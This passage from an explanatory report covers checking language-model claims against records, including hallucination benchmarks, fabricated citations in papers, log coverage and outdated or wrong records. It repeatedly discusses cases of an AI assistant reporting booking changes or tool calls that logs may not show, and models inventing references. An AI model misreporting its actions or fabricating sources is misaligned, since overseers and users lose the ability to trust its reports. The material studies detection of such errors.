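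Wei and colleagues replaced the single article with Google Search. Their checker, SAFE, extracts claims and removes those irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a model writes five search queries one at a time, taking earlier results into account, and judges the claim from the search snippets. The paper also introduced LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE agreed with paid annotators 72% of the time. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76.

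Google's results change from day to day, so two evaluations of the same answer may use different evidence. To make its results reproducible, *IUQ* uses only 50 of the LongFact prompts, all on subjects with a Wikipedia article, and checks the answers against those articles. This keeps the evidence stable, but the test no longer covers subjects that Wikipedia lacks, where models are more likely to invent facts.

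### Scores of recent models

LongFact has become too easy for newer models. According to *HalluHard*, GPT-5 family models get about 1% of their LongFact claims wrong, even without web access. Most LongFact topics are well documented online.

*HalluHard* (February 2026) contains questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code. Half of the questions about research papers come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Models must cite a source for each factual claim. The judge finds the source on the web, reads its text, and counts the claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or does not support what the model wrote. Selected results follow, in per cent.

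| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |

These error rates, including the 84% for Opus 4.5 on research, can count true statements as errors, because a statement fails if its reference is wrong or if its source contains only part of it. The averages also mix two units, because the figures for code are shares of whole answers and the others are shares of claims. Comparing rows is more informative. Web search sharply reduced errors on research and medicine, but it slightly increased GPT-5.2's errors on legal cases and Opus 4.5's errors on code.

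Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as the record in *LongWiki*, the long-answer part of their 2025 benchmark. They generate new questions for each evaluation so that a model cannot have memorised them. Since they define a hallucination as a conflict with the training data, they have to assume that the models were trained on Wikipedia. *HalluHard* objects that a model may have learned a claim from another page that disagrees with Wikipedia, in which case the claim conflicts with the article but not with the training data.

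Google's FACTS benchmark combines several tasks. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8% overall. In the part that measures how well an answer keeps to a supplied document, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, GPT-5 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. On short questions without web access, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and Opus 4.5 30.6%. In *HalluHard*, Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5 without search, with error rates of 60.0% and 71.8% respectively. The reversal may have several causes, since the tasks differ. One is probably that declining to answer lowers a score for correct answers but adds nothing to a rate of false claims.

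For the newest models, the only available figures sometimes come from the developer, and it can be unclear what records the answers were checked against. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. It warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the rates do not apply to everyday use. It doesn't state what it checked the answers against.

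OpenAI's launch announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later returned to the original values. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the changed ones. OpenAI attributed changes of this kind to differences between evaluation runs and settings. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card omitted even the number of test items. Astra's rate was lower in both versions, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement would remain with a different record or a different rule for *not found*.

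### How a document differs from a log entry

A document is someone's testimony, written for a purpose and on a particular date. The checker has to work out which parts of it bear on the claim, because a document, unlike a log entry, has no fields to compare with the claim directly.

Suppose a model claims that a town museum "opened in 1974". An anniversary brochure dates the museum to 1974, when the council founded it, but a newspaper from May 1975 describes the first visitors. Both documents can be accurate. Whether the claim is true depends on whether "opened" means that the museum was founded or that it admitted visitors, and neither document was written to settle that.

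A document's purpose affects what it leaves out. An obituary of Anna Berg may credit her with exhibitions that a team designed, because its author wanted to honour her. A museum's brochure may call its collection the largest in the region to attract visitors. A checker can take the obituary as good evidence of Berg's dates of birth and death, and the brochure as good evidence of the museum's address, but both are weaker evidence for the praise they contain.

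A document's date also limits which claims it can support. A page from 1989 that names Berg as director supports the claim that she ran the museum in 1989. It doesn't show who ran the museum in 1990, although its present tense may lead a checker to read it as current.

People can also agree on something false. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gives as an example the belief that people use only 10% of their brains. A checker that searches for this claim will find many pages that repeat it.

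Careful readers of the same document can reach different verdicts, as FEVER's annotators did. To test the judge in *HalluHard*, two postgraduates read the sources behind more than 120 claims from ten model answers about research. The work took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. They still disagreed about whether the source supported the claim in 7.5% of cases.

### Checking that a cited work exists

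Of all factual claims, the claim that a cited work exists can be checked in the way closest to a log lookup. A title is a fixed string of words, and publishers want people to find it. Agrawal and colleagues therefore labelled references automatically by searching for their titles. They asked each of several models for 1,000 titles on computer science, searched Bing for every title in quotation marks, and labelled a reference as hallucinated if the search returned nothing. Four experts then labelled 100 of GPT-4's references by hand. One agreed with the search on all 100, and the others on 99 each.

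In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before publication, and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They searched for each title in two large scholarly databases and found matches for 95.1% of the references. Many of the more than five million left over were websites or other non-academic sources, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. After the team removed the non-academic sources and repaired the titles, 1.54% of references were still unmatched, and the team searched for these on Google Scholar.

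Some real works remained unmatched even then, so Zhao and colleagues did not call any single reference fabricated. They treated the unmatched rate from before language models were widely used as their method's normal error rate, and counted only the excess over it. For example, if 1% of references went unmatched before and 1.4% did now, the estimate would be 0.4%. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Extending the trend to the end of the year gave an estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

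This method gives a rate for a whole collection, but an editor cannot use it to identify which references to remove. It also assumes that the ordinary error stayed constant. If authors began to cite more works that the databases miss, the excess would rise even without any fabrication. The team found higher rates in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of machine writing, which supports its interpretation.

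Showing that a particular reference is hallucinated takes more evidence than a failed title search. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined papers on computing education. Of the 904 references that appeared to cite venues in that field, 239 had no match in a title search. The researchers called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches by hand also failed and they could show that some of its details were made up. They accepted references with missing authors if they could still identify the work.

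Definitions like these explain why counts differ so much. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in the *Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who also covered about 2.5 million papers, all biomedical. They checked the 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for articles, and found 4,046 that were fabricated. That is far below the estimate of Zhao and colleagues, who covered other fields and also counted references without an identifier. Topaz and colleagues found a similar trend, though, with one paper in 2,828 containing a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

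A reference can also be partly right. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an evaluation by Rao and Callison-Burch, who checked machine-written references field by field across 931 papers and found that the DOI was the field most often wrong. If a reference to a real work has the wrong DOI, a checker that looked up only the DOI would reject it, and one that looked up only the title would miss the error.

Simple lookups could catch many of the fabricated references that reviewers miss. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. Each of the 53 had passed three to five reviewers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with such references at three language processing conferences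 in 2024 and 2025. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 preprints that contained unmatched references with their journal versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the journal versions.

### Why existence does not show support

A title search can confirm that a cited work exists, but not that it supports the claim. If a model writes that a museum's visitor numbers doubled after 1980 and cites a real history of the museum, the search will find the book even if it gives no visitor numbers. *MuninAI* describes a framework, CiteTracer, that therefore checks separately whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. The second check requires the full procedure of search and judgement, applied to the text of the cited work.

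*HalluHard* measured both kinds of failure on its research questions.

| Model | Wrong reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With web search, both models nearly always cited a real work correctly. But at least 45% of GPT-5.2's claims and 22% of Opus 4.5's cited a real work that did not support them, and checking only that the work exists would have missed all of these errors. These minimums assume that every claim with a wrong reference also had unsupported content.

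The researchers suspect that titles are easier for a model to get right because many web pages repeat them, while the details of a paper often appear only in its full text. Much of that text is in PDF files, which the tested models could not open from their search results. Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often than GPT did, and GPT cited more research papers. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could read.

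## When the record says nothing

Many checks find no matching entry. The mail assistant's log contained no search for Bob, and even the largest scholarly databases lack some real works that papers cite. A checker can count a missing entry against the claim only if the record is complete enough and the checker searched it well enough.

### Closed and open worlds

Database researchers distinguish two ways to interpret a missing entry. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement missing from the record is false, while under the open-world assumption its truth is unknown. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) illustrates the closed-world assumption with an airline's list of flights. If the list has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a reader will conclude that the flight does not connect those cities, because airlines list only the routes they fly.

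Another of Reiter's examples has four teachers, three students and a table with four entries, each pairing a teacher with a student. The table lists two teachers for student B, so if a user asks who does not teach B, the natural answer is the other two. Under the open-world assumption the answer is nobody, because no entry states that either of them does not teach B. To answer all such questions, someone would have to add the eight missing pairs as explicit denials. In most databases the denials would far outnumber the facts, so the closed-world assumption saves much work. But Reiter writes that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented".

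The closed-world assumption can also contradict the record itself. Suppose a shop's record contains the entry "Mia or Tom approved the refund", because the two share a login. The entry does not establish that Mia approved it, so the assumption implies that she did not. It implies the same about Tom, but the two conclusions together contradict the entry. Reiter shows that this cannot happen in consistent databases of Horn clauses, a restricted type of statement that excludes such either-or entries. A plain list of events meets that condition.

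*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes the closed-world assumption as reasonable for a company's own orders, university enrolment and membership of major sports leagues. Enrolment requires a formal sign-up, so a person who never signed up is not a student. In large databases of general facts, such as Wikidata, a fact doesn't depend on having an entry, so the open-world assumption fits better.

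Either assumption fails if a checker applies it to everything. In an example from the same survey, a database lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland only. Under the closed-world assumption, a checker correctly judges the claim that she was an Australian citizen false, but it wrongly judges the claim that she was a French citizen false too. Under the open-world assumption, it judges both claims unknown, and it could never judge a claim of this kind false.

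### Statements of local completeness

A checker can avoid this choice by treating only part of the record as closed. A completeness statement specifies which part. Let K be the record, K* an ideal record with every true fact in it, and σ a selection such as "calls made in conversation 4471". The record is complete for σ if

σ(K) = σ(K*).

For the railway, the statement might be "the log contains every call that the assistant made in this session". If that is true and the log has no booking change, the log contradicts the assistant's claim to have changed the booking. Without the statement, the verdict would be *not found*.

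A useful completeness statement specifies the type of event, the run and the period. "The log is complete" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether the log also covers the scripts that tool calls start. Someone also has to establish that the statement is true, and a count from another source can help. In the survey's example, Curie received 37 awards and the database lists two, so its coverage of her awards (which the survey calls recall) is 2/37, or about 5.4%. If the reservation server counted 12 requests from a conversation and the log contains the same 12, the checker can treat the log of that conversation as closed. If the log has only nine of them, coverage is 75%, and a missing entry doesn't contradict an assertion that a request was made.

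Some facts can have only one value, so a record that lists the value is complete. A person has one birthplace, so a correct entry for Warsaw rules out every other city. A looser rule, the partial completeness assumption, covers facts that can have several values. It assumes that if the record lists any value for a subject, it lists them all. Razniewski and colleagues report that the rule often holds in practice, but it fails in their own example, where the record omits Curie's Russian and French citizenships.

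### The weight of an empty result

Even when nobody can confirm that the record is complete, an empty search result changes the probability that a claim is false. Let p be the probability, before the check, that the claim is true, and let c be the record's coverage. Assume for now that the search finds every relevant entry and that no entry supports or contradicts a false claim.

Take 1,000 claims with p = 0.9 and c = 0.99. Of the 900 true claims, 9 have no entry, and neither do any of the 100 false ones. The checker therefore returns *not found* 109 times, and 100 of those claims, or 92%, are false. With c = 0.80, the record lacks 180 of the true claims, so only 100 of the 280 unmatched claims, or 36%, are false. In general,

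P(false | not found) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p(1 − c)).

The term p(1 − c) is the probability that a claim is true but missing from the record. The table gives the result for models of different accuracy.

| Coverage | p = 0.50 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 83% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% |

Suppose a record covers 99% of the facts a model might state. If the model is right half the time, a claim with no match in the record is almost certainly false. If the model is right 99% of the time, an unmatched claim is about as likely to be true as false. A record that was complete enough to identify an older model's fabrications may therefore be too incomplete to identify a better model's.

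Equivalently, finding no match in the record multiplies the odds that a claim is false by 1/(1 − c), which is 5 at 80% coverage and 100 at 99%. For p = 0.9, coverage must reach about 99.4% before an unmatched claim is 95% likely to be false.

Searches also miss entries. Retrieval recall, r, is the share of relevant entries that the search finds, and c × r replaces c in the formula. With 99% coverage and 80% recall, c × r is 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, and the probability of falsehood drops from 92% to 35%. A perfect log would raise that probability only to 36%, while 99% recall would raise it to 85%, so in this case the railway would gain more from improving the search.

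False claims often have a relevant entry in the record. If the assistant gives the wrong departure time, the checker will usually find the booking with the right one and return *contradicted*. As the record contradicts more of the false claims, a smaller share of the unmatched claims is false. If it contradicts half of them, with p = 0.9, c = 0.80 and a perfect search, the unmatched claims consist of 50 false ones and 180 true ones, so only 22% are false.

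### What the formula takes to be independent

The formula uses the record's coverage of the model's true claims, but people usually measure coverage on a different sample. The two figures agree only if a fact's presence in the record is independent of whether the model states it. This is doubtful for documents, because models learn from text and so probably state well-documented facts more often than obscure ones. Razniewski and colleagues also describe experiments in which a long Wikipedia article about a subject reliably indicated that the database's facts about that subject were complete.

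Accuracy is probably also lower for subjects that few people write about, so an average p and an average c give a misleading answer for any particular claim. It is better to estimate both separately for each type of claim, for example famous and little-known people, or bookings and refunds. The same goes for retrieval recall, which may be high for a test set of tidy entries and much lower for unusual ones.

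Several empty results from one run may also have a single cause. If the log loses each entry independently with probability 1%, the chance that it loses the entries for three particular calls is one in a million. But if the logger is down 1% of the time and the agent made all three calls within a few seconds, the chance is close to one in a hundred. A checker that treats the three results as independent will be far too confident that the agent made the calls up.

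### Estimating coverage

The simplest way to estimate a log's coverage is to make test calls and count how many appear in the log. If the railway makes 300 test calls and finds all of them, it can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 99%, because with lower coverage the chance of finding all 300 would be under 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. Finding all of 40 calls, the number in Maxwell's test of a logging proxy, would support a lower bound of only about 93%. The test calls also have to use every route the assistant can use, in similar proportions.

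With a second record, a log's coverage can be estimated without test calls. Razniewski and colleagues describe the method, which biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches seven fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. The next day, 40% of the fish caught are marked, so the seven were about 40% of the fish, and the pond holds about 17. For the railway, suppose the proxy's log contains 200 calls, the reservation server's log contains 150, and 120 calls are in both. The proxy logged 120 of the server's 150 calls, so its log covers about 80% of all calls, and there were about 250 calls in total.

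This works only if the two logs lose calls for unrelated reasons. If a network failure removes the same calls from both, the logs will still match and the estimate of coverage will be too high. Results on real databases have been mixed. In one set of experiments on Wikidata, similar estimators treated each volunteer's edit as a sample from the world and converged on the true number of items for five of the eight classes.

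### Five causes of an empty result

An estimate of coverage applies to a whole class of claims. For a single important claim, a checker can look for why the search found nothing. Suppose the assistant reports that it moved booking 8812 at 9:15, but the search finds no entry for the move. The possible causes below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to test.

| Cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The record ended before the event | Compare the claimed time with the last entry |
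| The log has the entry, but the search missed it | Search again by one field at a time, and search for an entry that certainly exists |
| Another system logged the event | Search the other logs for the booking number |
| The event took place, but nothing logged it | Look for its effect in the database and for gaps in the log's numbering |
| The event did not take place | Look for an effect that it must have had, in a record that would show it |

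If the last entry in a railway's event log is from 9:12, the log can't confirm or refute a claim about 9:15. Some systems write entries in batches, so a checker may need to wait and search again. A lack of new entries could mean that nothing happened or that the logger is broken. To distinguish the two, the railway can have the logger write a short entry every minute, even when nothing happens.

Searches often fail because entries were badly recorded. Researchers in process mining, which reconstructs how organisations work from their event logs, have catalogued such faults. *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (2025) sorts them into missing, incorrect, imprecise and irrelevant data, and lists unsynchronised clocks, coarse timestamps and corrupted data among the causes. *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (2025) describes how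 events can also be logged late, after events that they preceded. A search of entries from 9:10 to 9:20 would miss a booking change made in that period if the software recorded it at 9:31 or recorded only the date.

Some entries lack a field. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) deals with events whose activity name or timestamp is missing. A search for the tool "change_booking" at 9:15 relies on both fields, so it won't return an entry missing either one. Searching for the booking number alone would find it.

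One task can leave entries in several logs. *Towards a Taxonomy of Software Log Smells* (2024) points out that this scattering makes event logs harder to analyze, although it is not a fault in ordinary software logs, which programmers write for other purposes. At the railway, the assistant might pass the change to a payment service that logs it under its own reference. If the two systems share no identifier, the checker has to match entries by time and amount, which is weaker evidence.

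If the reservation database shows the 9:40 but no log has an entry for the change, something still moved the booking, possibly the assistant or a clerk. A gap in the log's numbering would suggest a lost entry rather than a call that bypassed the logger. The checker should also read the logger's settings, because some systems filter out routine entries or merge several into one.

A missing entry is not enough for the checker to conclude that an event never took place. Suppose the assistant claims to have moved a booking from the 9:10, but the database still shows the 9:10, and the reservation server, which has to receive every change, has a complete log with no request for this booking. Together, these records contradict the claim. The database alone would not, because someone could have moved the booking and then moved it back. Reading the fare conditions changes nothing in the database,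 so only a log of reads can settle whether the assistant read them. If that log is incomplete and has no entry for the read, the verdict remains *not found*.

### When a log shows what failed but not why

A log can contain every relevant event and still leave the cause of a failure open. *SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) is a test that includes such cases. It is based on 90 public reports in which engineers explain a system failure. The language model GPT-5.2 used each report to write a detailed description of the system and how it failed, and then a program that generates a matching log. The logs average 56,000 lines. The agent under test searches the log with Python and writes a report on what went wrong. Two model judges then compare this report with a reference report.

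The description of each failure specifies which internal events are logged, so some causes never appear in the log, and the reference report must leave them open. The agent has to label its conclusions "highly likely", "moderately supported" or "speculative", based on the weakest important step in its reasoning.

One task is based on a 2016 outage at Buildkite, whose service builds and tests software. The 43,368-line log shows that the database became overloaded, that the web servers' health checks failed because they depended on it, and that the load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers, then turned visitors away. The log does not show why the database became overloaded. The reference mentions a traffic spike, reduced capacity and a change in how the system pooled its connections, but does not identify which of them caused the overload.

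A checker would mark "the database was overloaded" as *supported* by this log and "a traffic spike overloaded the database" as *not found*. More lines of the same kind would not show what caused the overload. The claim that service later returned to normal is also *not found*, because the simulated log stops two minutes after the last major repairs, when some requests were still failing. A longer log could settle that claim.

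An agent that states the traffic spike as fact loses marks for uncertainty, one of seven aspects the judges score. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score of the 14 models tested, at 0.73 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, and GLM-5, the best open model, scored 0.49. The strongest models scored close to the maximum on the main diagnosis, but they typically levelled off between 0.7 and 0.8 on the sequence of events and on supporting their conclusions with log entries. Recognising that the evidence leaves a question open is a separate skill, and most of GPT-5.5's errors on the terminal questions in HalluWorld came from probes meant to test this skill.

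The judges see the reference but not the log. If the reference overlooked a line that identifies the cause, an agent that found the line could lose marks for overconfidence. Iakovlev and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on how accurately the references reflect the logs. To reduce such errors, they accepted a reference only after a model found no errors in it in several consecutive checks. The logs are also simpler than real ones, since they include only the parts of the system needed to explain the failure. An engineer facing a real outage would have to search through more irrelevant entries, and nobody would have decided in advance which causes the log leaves out.

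### False claims that no document contradicts

Documents often lack the evidence needed to refute a false claim. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, studied how professional fact-checkers deal with this. They took 100 misleading claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 that text-based checking could not handle, such as claims about manipulated images. For the other 75, they identified the main way the fact-checkers had refuted each claim.

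| Main grounds for refuting the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence that contradicts it directly | 20 |
| The claimant's source or reasoning does not support it | 35 |
| It comes from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| No trusted evidence supports it | 5 |
| Expert statements alone | 1 |

One claim was that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. No document from before the fact-check stated that vaccine production would not harm sharks, because nobody had a reason to write one. The fact-checkers instead found that the claim was based on the false premise that the vaccines used squalene, a substance obtained from sharks.

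This kind of refutation requires knowing what the claimant relied on. If a program receives only the sentence about sharks, nothing in its input marks a page about squalene as evidence against it. Glockner and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because recognising the document that refutes a claim would require already knowing that the claim is false. They suggest tracing each claim to its origin first. This can be easier for a language model's claim than for a rumour, provided that a log shows which documents the model retrieved.

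Refuting the reasoning behind a claim does not prove that the claim is false. By the strict definitions of the three verdicts, many of these 75 claims would be *not found*, but the fact-checkers rated them false or mostly false. The formula for silence helps explain why that can be reasonable. In 2021, PolitiFact gave a rating of true or mostly true to fewer than 10% of the claims it selected. With p = 0.1 and a coverage of 50%, an unmatched claim is about 95% likely to be false. With p = 0.9 and the same coverage, the figure is 18%. Rating unmatched claims false therefore suits claims that someone has picked out as suspicious, but not ordinary answers from a model that is usually right.

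Tests of automatic fact-checkers can hide the problem, because counter-evidence appears once a human fact-checker has published an article. Glockner and colleagues examined MultiFC, a dataset that pairs real claims with web search results. Of its 16,244 misinformation claims, 69.7% came with at least one result that was a fact-checking article or repeated a verdict on the claim. They also trained a model to predict PolitiFact's verdicts. It scored 59.3 out of 100 on claims with such leaked evidence and 25.9 on the others. The gap was smaller for Snopes, at 68.7 and 57.2, partly because most Snopes verdicts are "false" and easy to guess.

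Excluding pages newer than the claim, as AVeriTeC does, makes a test more realistic but leaves less evidence to find. Glockner and colleagues read the search results for 100 false claims in which their program had found no leak. Only 15 of the claims had refuting evidence from outside fact-checks. For 40, the search returned pages that supported the claim. In 35 of those cases the pages were also misinformation, and in the other five the claim had become true after it was first made. A checker that found these pages would have returned *supported* for a claim that was false when it was made.

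The sample covers claims that two American sites chose to investigate, mostly about English-speaking countries with plenty of official documents. The proportions may well differ elsewhere.

### Who bears the cost of scoring silence as false

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about famous people, of which 98% are true, and 1,000 about little-known people, of which 80% are true. The documents cover 95% of the true claims in the first group and 60% in the second. If *not found* counts as false, the model scores 93% on famous people and 48% on little-known ones, so a real difference of 18 points is measured as 45. The checker rejects 320 true statements about little-known people and only 49 about famous ones. A developer who trains on these scores rewards the model for avoiding little-known people.

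Excluding unmatched claims from a model's score would not protect people from false accusations. If a model invents a criminal conviction for a local nurse, a search will probably find nothing, so the invention is left out of the score, as is any true but unrecorded statement about her training. It is safer to withhold a serious accusation until someone finds support for it, without recording it as false.

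A checker may return *not found* for a fact reported in a small language because it searched in the wrong language or because the report isn't online. If a Faroese newspaper reports a council election online but the checker searches only in English, the fact is in the record and a search in Faroese would fix the problem. If the report exists only on paper, no online search will find it, and the checker would need access to an archive or a person who has read the newspaper. Razniewski and colleagues list printed documents and web pages that no other page links to among the reasons why databases are incomplete.

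The verdict on a recent event can change with time. A collection that ends in June has nothing on a resignation in July, whether or not it happened. Even the live web may have little for the first few hours. Glockner and colleagues note that misinformation spreads when people want answers faster than credible sources can supply them, so a search in those hours can find nothing on either a true report or a false one. A checker can store the date of the search with the verdict and repeat the search a week later.

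## When the record is wrong, outdated or contradicts itself

A checker can find the right entry and still return the wrong verdict if the entry is wrong. Suppose a clerk swapped two digits, and the town archive lists the museum's opening as 1947 instead of 1974. The checker would then mark a model's correct answer of 1974 as *contradicted* and an incorrect answer of 1947 as *supported*.

When a record is wrong, checking against it can flag a true claim or accept a false one. The second error is harder to notice because people usually recheck flagged claims, and may then find the mistake in the record, but have no reason to recheck a claim that the record supports. Wrong entries can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose models are tested on 1,000 facts and the record is wrong about 20 of them. A model that gets every fact right scores 98%, while a model that has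 memorized the record, including its mistakes, scores 100%.

To find false claims that were marked *supported*, a checker has to compare some of the supported claims with a second source. In this example, 2% of the second model's supported claims are false, so a random sample of 100 of them has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one false claim. The second source only helps if it did not copy the first.

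### Entries that were wrong from the start

Some mistakes are easy to spot because they contradict the rest of the record, such as a train listed as arriving before it left. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) gives a less obvious example. Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, which makes him 34. A program can search for such contradictions, but it will miss a wrong date that fits everything else, such as 1947 for the museum. Finding that error requires an independent account of the event, such as a newspaper from the week of the opening.

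When someone finds a mistake in a record, it is better to add a correction than to overwrite the entry. The correction identifies the old entry, gives the right value and has its own date. Suppose that on Monday the fare database wrongly lists a ticket as refundable, the assistant repeats this to a customer, and staff correct the entry on Tuesday. If they overwrite the value, an auditor on Wednesday will probably conclude that the assistant made the refund up. If they add a correction, the auditor can see that the claim matched the record at the time and that the error came from the database. The auditor can also find and recheck other claims checked against the wrong value, including those that passed.

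### The Post Office Horizon case

For more than a decade, British courts relied on wrong records from Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold, and the sub-postmaster who ran the branch counted how much there was. If the count was lower, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to repay the shortfall. When a software error made the calculated figure too high, a shortfall appeared although no money was missing.

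Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found in December 2019 that errors in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

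Horizon's figures contradicted the sub-postmasters' true claim that no money was missing and supported the false claim that some was. Recounting the cash could not settle the matter, because the mistake was in the figure the count was compared with. Evidence against that figure had to come from elsewhere, such as receipts for individual transactions or similar complaints at other branches.

The law made such evidence harder to use. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. A 1999 Act repealed that requirement, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. Sub-postmasters could not easily provide that evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the information about Horizon's faults. A person who disputes a record therefore needs access to the system's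 error reports as well as its entries.

### Entries overtaken by events

An entry can also be correct at first and become wrong later. Suppose the railway raises its fee for changing a ticket from £5 to £10 on 1 March, but staff don't update the database until 4 March. If the new entry contains only "£10", with no start date, a checker will reject every earlier statement that the fee was £5, including the true ones from February.

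Two dates solve this. One states from when the fee applies, and the other states when staff entered it.

| The assistant says the fee is £5 on | Fee that applied | Fee in the database | What the checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | £5 | £5 | the claim was true |
| 2 March | £10 | £5 | the claim was false, but it matched the record |
| 5 March | £10 | £10 | the claim was false, and the record had the right fee |

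The checker could not tell the second case from the third if it had only the first date, and it would accept the false claim of 2 March if it had only the second date.

An old entry is more likely to be outdated if it describes something that changes often. A fee last confirmed three years ago needs rechecking, unlike a birth date confirmed at the same time. The railway can give each fee a review date and have the checker return *not found* after that date instead of the old fee.

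The answer keys of published tests can go out of date in the same way. Bang and colleagues give an example from TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. One question is about which Asian countries have legal "weed", and the stored answer is that recreational use is illegal in all of them. After the test was published, Thailand decriminalised cannabis and then reversed course. A model that named Thailand during that period would have lost marks for an up-to-date answer. The question also doesn't specify recreational use, so an answer about medical cannabis could be correct even when the stored answer was also correct.

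### Changes that nothing has recorded yet

Even a carefully dated record lags behind the world, which matters when an agent acts on earlier checks. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the example of an agent helping a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready, and then Oma edits a required field. The result of the check is still in the agent's input and still true of the earlier draft, but it is no longer evidence about the draft the agent would submit.

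The paper gives formal rules for when a system may rely on such a result. Let e₁, …, eₙ be the events in a trace, and suppose that event eᵢ supports a claim c. In simplified form, the support is current if

there is no later event eⱼ (j > i) that invalidates eᵢ as support for c.

If the trace contains Oma's edit, the edit invalidates the earlier check of the form. The safeguard, a program that approves or rejects the agent's actions, then does not mark the new draft as ready until the agent has new evidence. The developer has to specify which events invalidate which checks. For example, replacing the photograph should invalidate the photograph check but not the choice of a UK renewal.

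This rule is not enough if the edit is missing from the trace. A service may observe Oma's change to the draft late or not at all. Until it does, no event invalidates the old check, so the check still counts as current. Alglave and Cousot therefore have the safeguard approve an action only if it is acceptable in every state the world could be in, given what the services have observed. If Oma could have edited the draft since the last reading, one possible state contains an incomplete form, so the safeguard has to refuse.

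The paper acknowledges that a safeguard that refuses everything would also satisfy this condition. To approve every acceptable action and no others, the safeguard needs observations that distinguish any two states requiring different decisions. Rereading the draft helps, but Oma could edit it again before the agent acts. A common solution in software is to number the versions. The agent asks the passport service to mark version 7 as ready, and the service refuses if the draft is now version 8.

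The paper is a mathematical framework with one small worked example, so it provides no evidence of how often agents rely on outdated checks. It does suggest a more careful way to word a report. A successful check at 10:02 in the trace supports the claim "the form was complete at 10:02", but it supports "the form is complete" only if nothing could have changed since.

### Entries linked to the wrong thing, or altered

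A correct fact becomes an error if someone attaches it to the wrong person, object or period. If a clerk moves booking 8812 but logs the change under 8821, then 8812 has an unexplained change and 8821 has an entry for a change that never happened. Finding both faults at once is a strong sign of a mislinked entry, and the remedy is to correct them together.

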